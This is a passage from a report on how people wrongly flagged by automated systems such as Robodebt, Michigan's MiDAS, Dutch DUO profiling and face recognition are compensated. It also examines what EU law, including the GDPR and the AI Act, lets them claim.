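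The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal against Carney's decisions or change its practice. Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal, so the department could accept a ruling against one debt and keep using the same calculation for everyone else. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the arguments public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the decisions.

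The average Robodebt was about A$4,100. If the 424 debts were of average size, giving up all of them would have cost the government roughly A$1.7 million, or 0.1% of what it was claiming. An agency in this position has little financial reason to stop, however often it loses appeals.

The manager of the appeals branch, Ms Bundy, told the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling and that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). An agency can notice that the tribunal keeps rejecting one calculation without reading every decision, if it records why it loses each case and has someone with the power to suspend the calculation review the totals. Several of the inquiry's 57 recommendations aimed to stop officials ignoring relevant tribunal decisions.

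### The first settlement

Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019, the month the scheme ended. The government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected, and had paid back A$707.9 million by the settlement. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Justice Murphy approved the settlement on 11 June 2021.

The class had about 648,000 members, who fared very differently:

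| Situation | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged debt, at least partly repaid | 381,000 | Refund and a share of the A$112 million |
| Debt recalculated from other evidence, and the person had paid more than was owed | 13,000 | A share of the A$112 million |
| Averaged debt, nothing repaid | 52,000 | Debt cancelled |
| Other debts assessed from payslips, bank statements or similar evidence | 202,000 | No payment |

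Each group member's share of the settlement depended on how much they had repaid and how long they had been without the money, according to *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) by Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the average share was at most A$263. Group members did not have to register.

This pattern follows from the main legal claim, unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to return a gain it had no right to. The claim therefore depends on what the government received. Someone who spent a year fighting a false debt but paid nothing had no such claim. Someone who paid A$2,000 and became ill from the stress could recover that money and an amount for the government's use of it, but nothing for the illness.

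The applicants had also claimed damages for negligence, including for distress. Murphy thought this claim weak because he doubted that the government owed recipients a legal duty of care when it raised debts. The applicants also sought extra damages, alleging that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy found little evidence that they did, and observed that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

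The settlement provided restitution but not compensation. The repayments worked well because the government's own records showed who had paid and how much. The settlement did not cover lost work, illness or distress, although objectors had told Murphy about financial hardship, suicidal thoughts and, in some cases, suicide. It also released the government from similar claims by all group members, including the 254,000 who received no money. A court-appointed lawyer argued that these people should get another chance to leave the class, but Murphy allowed this only for the 680 people who had filed objections.

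### What the Royal Commission found

In August 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It published its findings on 7 July 2023 (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the judgment approving the second settlement, quotes at length the commission's account, which contradicts the idea that Robodebt was an innocent mistake. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers of the department's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal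 for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed, did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

The commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Morrison rejects the findings against him. The commission also concluded that by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended, it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Outside scrutiny failed partly because, the commission found, deception involving the Department of Social Services influenced a report by the Ombudsman.

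### Reopening a finished case

The new documents made it possible to bring a different claim, misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official exceeded their powers, that they knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they knew or recklessly ignored that someone would probably be harmed. It also requires actual damage. Unlike unjust enrichment, it can cover harm to people who never repaid anything.

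The lawyers did not have these documents in 2021. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* says they were not relevant to the claims in the original case. That is a little odd, because the applicants had alleged actual knowledge when they asked for extra damages. The original case was mostly about returning money, and it did not reveal what officials knew.

In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement long after the deadline. The parties reached a new agreement in mediation in July 2025, a month before the court was due to hear the application. Beach set aside the old settlement with both sides' consent and approved the new one on 23 June 2026.

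No court has therefore decided whether officials committed misfeasance, and the government again admitted no liability. Beach wrote that the tort is hard to prove but that the case was stronger for the period from 2017. The new compensation of A$475 million is more than four times the original settlement. The increase may be due to politics as well as evidence. Announcing the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government, formed by a rival party.

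With the evidence they had in 2021, the applicants might have won little more than refunds and interest if they had refused to settle and gone to trial. But the settlement required them to give up claims about harm to obtain money for interest. A settlement can avoid this by covering only restitution, or by letting people reopen their claims if an inquiry later shows that the government knew more than it had disclosed. The government would lose some certainty, but it is the party most likely to know what the missing documents contain.

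The Robodebt victims were able to seek compensation a second time because a new inquiry produced documents, their law firm took on much of the risk, and a commercial investor, Omni Bridgeway, agreed to fund the case. Beach accepted that probably no other investor would have done so. But he cut the investor's commission from the A$71.25 million it requested to A$35 million, because it had invested only about A$6 million and the case had settled early. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the investor has appealed. Investors may not fund future cases if courts cut commissions too far, but Beach thought this case too unusual to have that effect.

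### How the second settlement works

The government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. Gordon Legal, the law firm that brought the case, runs the scheme and uses government records to assign people to categories. Most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment.

| Situation | Fixed payment | Proof needed for it |
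|---|---|---|
| Repaid all or part of an averaged debt, or paid more than a recalculated debt | A$1,750 | None |
| Repaid none of an averaged debt, or paid no more than a recalculated debt | A$1,000 | Some financial loss, or other harm the law recognises |
| Debt never based on averaging | None | Not eligible |
| Close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and ill as a result | None | Individual assessment only |

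An individual assessment can cover financial losses, up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that follows from a loss, and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Claimants must show that the debt probably contributed materially to the harm, and an injury claim needs support from a medical practitioner. One objector pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford a doctor at the time, so they have no medical records. Beach expected the administrator to take a sensible approach to missing documents.

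About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The settlement averages A$3,800 each, or about A$3,500 after the investor's commission and other deductions, but few people will get close to the average. Beach inferred that a large majority would choose fixed payments. If four in five did so and each received A$1,750, about A$10,600 would remain for each person with an individual assessment. If the assessed losses exceed the money available, the administrator will reduce them all by the same proportion. Any money left over goes back to the government.

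The law firm estimates that administration will cost A$56.9 million, or about A$455 per registered person. Payments to people who don't have to provide proof should be cheap to process, so the individual assessments probably account for much of the cost.

Many recipients of the compensation still depend on income-tested benefits, which a lump sum could reduce. Parliament therefore also had to exempt the payments from these tests, and the law doing so received royal assent on 18 September 2026 (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)).

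On 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still listed the fixed payments as expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and did not report that any had been made. Individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Beach had been told that these payments would be finished by the end of July 2028.

### The people who did not register

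Unlike in 2021, everyone had to register, even those who had received an automatic share of the first settlement. About 116,000 people registered by the deadline of 6 March 2026, which Beach put at around 34.4% of the group. He then admitted people who had registered after the deadline but by 15 May, which seems to account for most of the increase to 125,000.

His percentage implies a group of about 337,000, of whom about 221,000 had not registered by March. But in the 2021 figures, about 446,000 people fall into categories that can now claim, even excluding those who had paid no more than a recalculated debt. On that basis, only 28% registered and more than 320,000 did not. Beach did not explain how the percentage was calculated, so the number of people who missed out is uncertain but clearly large.

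People who did not register get no money, and they can no longer sue unless they had left the class. An objector argued that vulnerable people who had been paid automatically under the first settlement would not realise that they now had to register. Beach agreed that many might struggle with any official procedure, but he accepted the requirement because the new scheme was more complex. He did not treat the registration rate as a sign of either support or dissatisfaction.

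Complexity is a good reason to make people register for an individual assessment. It is a weaker reason to make them register for the A$1,750 payment, which requires no proof and goes to people the government has already identified and paid once. The limited size of the fund is a stronger reason. Paying A$1,750 to all 394,000 people who qualified for a share in 2021 would have cost about A$690 million. Dividing the fund equally among them would have given each person roughly A$1,100 and left nothing for serious harm. Those who registered can receive larger sums partly because most people did not register.

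### Small payments for an older error

Australia also used another unlawful method of dividing up people's income, called "income apportionment". From the early 1990s until December 2020, officials used it when a payslip did not match Centrelink's fortnights and didn't show which days a person had worked. A payslip of A$1,600 for four weeks could count as A$800 in each fortnight, even if the person had done all the work in the first. The errors could go in either direction, but they were probably much smaller than Robodebt's because the method spread a known payslip over a short period, whereas Robodebt spread a whole year's income.

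The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion. The debts are 19 years old on average, and people have fully repaid 97% of them. Officials would have to examine each debt by hand to find out whether income apportionment had changed it. The department argued that this would occupy thousands of staff for years and distress the people concerned.

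Parliament instead made the method lawful retrospectively, and the government offered small payments to people who apply between 30 January 2026 and 29 January 2027. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* gives the amounts for each debt:

| Size of the debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full amount of the debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
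| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

The amount depends on the size of the debt, not the size of the error. A person whose debt would have been the same under a lawful calculation gets as much as someone with the same size debt who was overcharged by hundreds of dollars. Basing payments on debt size avoids the manual review, but it can badly undercompensate people with large errors. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up legal claims over the use of apportionment in that debt. People whose fraud led to a debt are ineligible.

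The payment also does not cancel the debt. In a fact sheet, CSMC (2026) warns applicants that they may receive A$200 because the calculation was unlawful at the time and still have to repay the resulting debt. The government planned to resume processing about 160,000 paused debts.

Software can approve applications for debts under A$2,000 if a code in the agency's records shows that apportionment probably affected the debt. Only staff can refuse an application, and they handle every request for review, according to the Department of Social Services' *4.5.3.10 Eligibility*. Robodebt, by contrast, let a computer's inference stand against anyone who failed to answer.

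The same codes could have helped the agency find eligible people without waiting for them to apply. Old addresses and bank details would have made that difficult in many cases, and the government also wanted people to agree to give up their claims. But a person who has forgotten a debt from 2007 is unlikely to apply for A$200, even though the agency still has a record of the debt.

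## Other wrongful flags: fraud detection, police prediction and face recognition

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt each led to a national inquiry and a large compensation programme. Few wrongful flags get that much attention. In the five cases below, from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, compensation depended on a lawsuit or the agency's decision to pay. Payments ranged from an average of £63 to US$300,000.

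### Michigan's unemployment benefits

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a US$52 million computer system called MiDAS to decide which benefit claimants had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions and that the agency had automatically added large fines. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and others who still fail credit checks.

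The agency first estimated that these decisions had affected more than 40,000 people. Carr puts the error rate at 93%. The state reimbursed people for lost benefits, but many spent the refund on legal fees from fighting the accusation.

In 2015 Grant Bauserman and two others brought a class action for damages. They had to file within six months of the event that gave rise to their claim, and three courts chose three different events, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in its 2019 opinion:

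| Court | Event that started the six months | Result for the three plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Claims | Notice withdrawing the fraud finding | All in time |
| Court of Appeals | Original notice alleging fraud | All too late |
| Supreme Court | Seizure of wages or a tax refund | Two in time, one too late |

The Supreme Court reasoned that the plaintiffs were suing over lost property, so the six-month limit ran from when the agency took it. This limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A woman whose tax refund the agency seized in spring 2014 would have had to sue by that autumn, when she might still have been appealing and probably didn't know that thousands of others had received the same accusation. A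 six-month limit works badly for a systematic error, which becomes visible only once many people compare their cases, though it may be reasonable for a dispute about a single decision. The class also excluded people whom the agency had accused but who never had to pay.

Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement in October 2022, three months after the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages under the state constitution. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), payments were to be made by the end of March, by which time some class members had waited almost nine years.

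MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) has the most detailed figures. Of 8,205 eligible people, 3,206 (39%) claimed, which is about 8% of the 40,000 in the agency's first estimate. Interest brought the fund to nearly US$21 million, of which the lawyers were to get about US$6.6 million. After other fees, US$13.2 million remained for the claimants. Two-thirds of that was for economic losses, or about US$2,745 per claimant. The rest was for hardship such as evictions and bankruptcies, and 969 people were due to receive an average of US$4,131.

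One of the lawyers said every class member would get back more than the agency had seized from them. This was possible partly because take-up was low. If all 8,205 had claimed, the money for economic losses would have come to about US$1,070 each.

At the final hearing, Nakeya Brown objected that the administrators had rejected her claim. The tax authorities had first seized her refund in April 2015, so she was within the time limit. But an administrative judge had ruled that she was not entitled to unemployment benefit because she had left her job voluntarily, which she denied. The class action judge sympathised but said he had no power to change that ruling. An earlier benefits ruling can therefore determine whether a person gets compensation, even if she still disputes it.

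### Dutch student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, plans to repay everyone it penalised after selecting them with a risk profile, even if they broke the rules or don't apply for repayment.

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012, DUO gave each recipient risk points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted them into six risk categories. Staff went through the list and chose whom to investigate. A contractor then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student was living with her parents, it reclaimed the difference and often added a fine.

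The profile was poor at finding fraud. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament from the education minister, reports that age and type of education had too little predictive value in random samples from 2014 and 2017 to justify their use. Distance helped only within certain ranges and only for students in higher education. The profile also put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk group twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then picked them for home visits six times as often, so in this case human review made the bias worse. Researchers found no sign that individual officials had discriminated on purpose, but staff instructions, such as not to visit student houses, may have contributed to the bias.

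DUO selected almost 25,000 students for a visit between 2012 and 2023. It penalised about 10,000 of them and visited about 12,000 others without penalising them. DUO found nothing it could act on in more than half of these visits, and nobody knows how many of the 10,000 penalised students were also innocent.

The refund does not require this information. In October 2024 a court in the province of Overijssel annulled one student's penalty. It held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process, and that the decision had no basis without that evidence. The minister concluded that the same reasoning applied to every other case. DUO had no other evidence, and it could hardly establish years later where a student had been living in 2014. In November 2024 the minister therefore decided to cancel all penalties from 2012 to June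 2023, including those that students had never challenged.

At that point only about 80 cases were still in progress, and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen a closed one. Together they made up about 1% of those penalised. If the state had waited for people to come forward, most of them might have received nothing.

The minister acknowledged that the state would also repay students who had cheated. In April 2026, after the government proposed to pay damages as well, member of parliament Boomsma objected that rewarding fraud was unjust and asked the government to offer damages only to people it had wrongly accused (*Motie van het lid Boomsma*, 2026). Many taxpayers would probably agree, but the proposal is hard to carry out. To separate the innocent from the guilty, DUO would have to rely on the home visits that the court had ruled out as evidence, or ask students to prove where they lived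 up to 14 years ago.

Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the offer of damages, which comes on top of the refund:

| Group | People | Fixed offer | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited, no penalty | About 12,000 | €500 | Not available |
| Visited and penalised | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest | Available, but the fixed offer then lapses |
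| Visited in pilots, 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | €500 or €2,000, as above | As above |

The €500 is unusual because it compensates people for being singled out even though they lost no money. Those who choose an individual assessment have to prove their losses and may receive less than €2,000. DUO does not have good records of the pilots, so people it visited during them have to contact the agency themselves.

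The scheme is expensive even though it offers fixed amounts. If all 26,000 people took the fixed offer, the payments would total about €30 million before interest. The ministry expects to spend €80 million on damages, around half of it on administration, which is about €1,500 per person, or three times what most of them will be offered. Part of this will go on individual assessments, and €4 million is for independent legal advice. Refunds come to a further €47 million, an average of €4,700 per penalised student, and the ministry has set aside €14 million to administer them.

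Payment has barely begun. *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (Erasmus Magazine, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the ministry was ready to distribute the first €200,000 among several dozen students. In its annual report, DUO (2026) puts repayments for the whole of 2025 at just over €326,000 including interest, less than 1% of the planned total. The decision that all 10,000 penalties were unlawful removed the need to argue over who was guilty, but DUO still has to calculate what each student is owed. It started with the simplest files. In others, the student has arrears on a loan from DUO or had already won part of the money back, so staff have to work out the correct sum. *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) reports that some addresses are out of date and that the agency has had to hire outside specialists. The ministry expects to finish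 the refunds in 2028 and the damages in 2030.

DUO is also handling the damages itself, although some students doubt that it can judge their claims objectively. The ministry justifies this by saying that one organisation can send the refund and the offer together.

### Predicted offenders in Pasco County

Michigan and DUO could at least return the money they had taken. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had mostly disturbed people's peace and invaded their privacy, which a refund could not undo.

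The sheriff's office drew up a list of "prolific offenders" who it thought would commit more crimes, using what Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, calls a crude computer algorithm. Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that later sued the sheriff. Deputies repeatedly visited the people on the list and their families, and looked for reasons to fine them, such as long grass, a missing house number or an unvaccinated pet. One deputy wrote in an email that the aim was "to get them to move away or go to prison".

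*Targeted*, a newspaper investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that the programme reached almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them minors. Deputies made more than 12,500 of these checks from September 2015 onwards, according to the version published by the Center for Health Journalism as *Targeted, Part One*. Deputies went to the home of one boy, Rio, at least 21 times in about five months. More than once they acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was on the list.

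Nobody can count the false positives here. A listed person who committed no further crime may have been wrongly flagged, or the visits may have deterred him. If deputies arrested him, they may have found an offence only because they were at his door every week. The plaintiffs avoided this problem by challenging the visits, which would have been unlawful even if the list had been accurate.

Four residents sued in 2021, and the sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. He admitted that deputies making the checks had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights by going beyond what any member of the public may do at someone's front door, interfering with family relationships, and restricting the plaintiffs' liberty without due process. He also promised never to revive the programme, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The sheriff's office had already told the court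 that it no longer kept the list or made the visits, according to the Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Tampa area sheriff drops controversial intelligence program*.

The four plaintiffs shared US$105,000 (Reason, 2024), an average of US$26,250 each. At least one of them was not on the list. A deputy had told her that he was writing her citations because her son was on it. More than 99% of the people on the list got nothing from the settlement. The sheriff's admission about the visits covered only the plaintiffs' homes, so anyone else would still have to prove what happened at theirs.

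The settlement money came from a fund run by the Florida sheriffs' association, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. Such a fund ensures that claimants get paid, but it spreads the cost. A sheriff's office that pays little of that cost itself has less reason to drop a predictive policing programme before somebody sues.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

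Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of photographs and returns those that look most similar. It can return a convincing lookalike even if the culprit is not in the collection. Unlike the people on the Pasco list, someone arrested after such a match can sometimes prove that the police have the wrong person.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software matched his driving licence photo to security video of a man suspected of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. At first Williams wanted only an apology and a change in police practice, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). When that failed, he sued. More than three years later, in June 2024, the city agreed to pay him US$300,000 and to restrict the use of the software, as Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in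 Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024) reported.

In a settlement reported in June 2025, a sheriff's office in Louisiana agreed to pay US$200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had spent nearly a week in jail after a false match (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). Williams and Reid both received far more than the typical claimant in Michigan, even though some claimants there had lost their homes. The difference reflects the legal route more than the harm, because Williams and Reid each negotiated over a single loss, whereas thousands of people in Michigan had to share a fixed sum.

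An arrest can be lawful even if the person is innocent, as long as the police had good enough grounds for suspicion at the time, so a false match alone is not enough to win such a case. Williams's lawyers therefore alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of his application for an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. They also pointed to the city's lack of a face recognition policy and its failure to train officers. Someone arrested after the police honestly described a weak match to a magistrate would probably have a harder case.

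A witness's identification can make a weak face recognition match look stronger than it is. If the police put the man the software suggested in a photo line-up, the witness may well choose him, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the culprit. The file then seems to contain two independent pieces of evidence, although the witness's choice depends on the software's match.

At the time of the Williams settlement, at least six people in the United States had reported false arrests after face recognition matches. All were Black, and three were arrested in Detroit, according to Metro Times. One was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when six officers came to her home. She spent 11 hours in detention on robbery and carjacking charges, which prosecutors dropped a month later.

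The true number is almost certainly higher than six. One of the lawyers on the Williams case told Fortune (2024) that people often face great pressure to plead guilty after a match and a line-up, especially if they have a criminal record and could expect a longer sentence. An innocent person who pleads guilty under that pressure appears in the statistics as a correct match. To address this, the settlement requires Detroit police to review their cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. This could help people who never sued, but the police are reviewing their own arrests, and the prosecutor still has to act on what they report.

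### British child benefit

When HMRC used travel records to suspend child benefit in 2025, about three in five of the claimants whose cases it has since closed turned out to be eligible. These families waited months for their money, not years like the Michigan claimants. HMRC had only stopped a regular payment, while DUO has to undo fines and debts from as far back as 2012.

HMRC was much less generous with compensation. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people, about 0.4% of those it had confirmed as eligible and almost the same share as in Pasco County.

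### What publicised cases hide

In all five cases, the authority either returned money to many people or compensated a few for further harm. Only DUO intends to do both for nearly everyone it penalised, and it has hardly started. Outside pressure mattered in most of the cases. DUO stopped using its profile after reports in June 2023 by a broadcaster and an investigative website. The two outlets had spoken to lawyers who had handled 376 cases, 97% of which involved students from ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). A newspaper exposed the Pasco programme, and the Michigan and Detroit settlements followed years of litigation.

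Cases that become public in this way are a biased sample. The sums in news reports come mostly from people who won or settled, so they overstate what a typical wrongly flagged person receives. The people in these cases also knew something had happened to them, because they lost money or the police came to their door. A customer whom an insurer rejects because of a score may never learn about the flag. All five authorities are also public bodies, and courts, parliaments, auditors and journalists obtained figures from them that a private company might never have to publish.

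The selection of cases also favours very bad tools. MiDAS was so inaccurate that its victims could eventually find one another and sue together. Suppose instead that a fraud system flags 40,000 people and is right about 95% of them. Each of the 2,000 people wrongly flagged has to argue with staff who have good statistical grounds to doubt them, and a lawyer or journalist who looks into a few dozen complaints may find that most came from guilty people. Those 2,000 people would need a procedure that works for one person at a time.

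## What the law lets a wrongly flagged person claim

Suppose a woman applies for a loan to buy a car. A scoring company wrongly rates her as a likely fraudster, the lender turns her down, and she pays €600 more to borrow elsewhere. No journalist or inquiry is looking into the tool, so she has to rely on the rights that everyone has. In the European Union she can often demand a review and an explanation, but in most legal systems she will find it much harder to recover the €600.

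### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

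Claims are difficult because two firms are involved, and each can say the other is responsible. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice better known as SCHUFA, concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

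The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not have given her one.

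The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". Article 22 clearly covers a lender that rejects 98% of the people with a fraud flag. If analysts look at other evidence and clear 40% of the people flagged, the flag may no longer decide the outcome, and Article 22 may not apply. Real review would help an innocent applicant. But she can't tell whether the analysts do more than confirm the flag, and the lender has an incentive to exaggerate how much they do.

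Governments can also create exceptions for fraud detection. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Such a law must still let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

### What an explanation has to contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. But the information she received from the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the assessment. The company supplied nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done enough. CK sued again, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in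 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The judgment confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach a result. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed list of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her score. Such an explanation could help the woman with the car loan. If she had not moved in ten years and learned that she would have passed without three recent changes of address, she would know that the company had confused her with somebody else.

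An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of the scores the company had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked the explanation against other cases. The EU court did not adopt the expert's proposals. A company that regards information as a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would put a trade secret at risk.

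According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated decision must enable a person to understand and challenge it. The claimant, CK, whose case concerned a €10 phone contract, had by then waited more than five years since her first court victory, and the case still had to return to court in Vienna.

### Damages require a breach of the law

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress. The leading case concerned Österreichische Post, an Austrian company that used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man felt offended by the party it had linked him to and claimed €1,000. The CJEU's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023) explains that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not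 reach any minimum level of seriousness. A claimant has to show a breach, damage and a causal link between them. National rules determine the amount.

Both the €600 and the distress could therefore count. The breach is harder to establish, because a false positive can be lawful. Suppose eight out of ten people with her score are committing fraud, and she is one of the two who are not. If the company used correct data and a sound method, had a legal basis for automating the decision, and offered a human review, it may have broken no rule by flagging her.

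She has a better case if the company mixed up two people's records, used data it should not have had, or automated the decision without a legal basis. Under the GDPR, the company has to be able to show that it complied with the regulation's principles, which helps her. She still has to show that the breach caused her loss. If the company ignored her request for an explanation, for instance, she could easily prove that breach, but it happened after the lender had turned her down, so it cannot have caused the €600 loss. She could claim only for harm caused by the silence, such as further distress, and even then she may not get money. In a Latvian case in 2024, the court accepted that an apology can be sufficient compensation for non-material harm if it fully makes up for that harm.

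### The AI Act's new rights

The EU's AI Act adds a right to complain and a right to an explanation, but neither provides compensation. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. Article 86 covers decisions made using AI for the high-risk purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human had the final say.

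The woman in the example probably can't use Article 86, because Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. She would have a right to an explanation under the Act if the lender had wrongly scored her as unable to repay, but she has none when she is wrongly accused of dishonesty, which is arguably worse. A benefit recipient would be in a stronger position, because Annex III also covers tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

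It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems.

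The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Articles 85 and 86 are in another chapter, so they appear to have applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A firm could argue that no such system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and a court will probably have to decide between them.

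Even if the claimant is right, the duties to keep logs and to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them are postponed. For now, people may have a right to ask about a system without anyone having to tell them it was used. According to the amending regulation's preamble, a type of system already on the market before the deadline can continue without additional obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. A private firm could therefore keep using an old tool well after 2027 without taking on these duties.

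### Defective products and financial loss

EU countries have to apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. In difficult cases, they can also presume a defect or a causal link.

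The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The €600, a refused benefit and a lost job are all examples. If the woman became depressed and a doctor diagnosed it, she could claim for treatment and lost earnings, but she would have to prove that a tool with a certain rate of false positives was defective and that it made her ill.

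A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with financial loss. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) compares the drafts the European Commission published in 2022. The table applies that comparison to the woman's possible losses, assuming she can prove the breach, defect or fault and the causal link.

| Harm | GDPR damages | Revised Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
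|---|---|---|---|
| €600 in extra borrowing costs | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Distress without an illness | Yes | No | Depended on national law |
| Diagnosed depression | Yes | Yes | Depended on national law |

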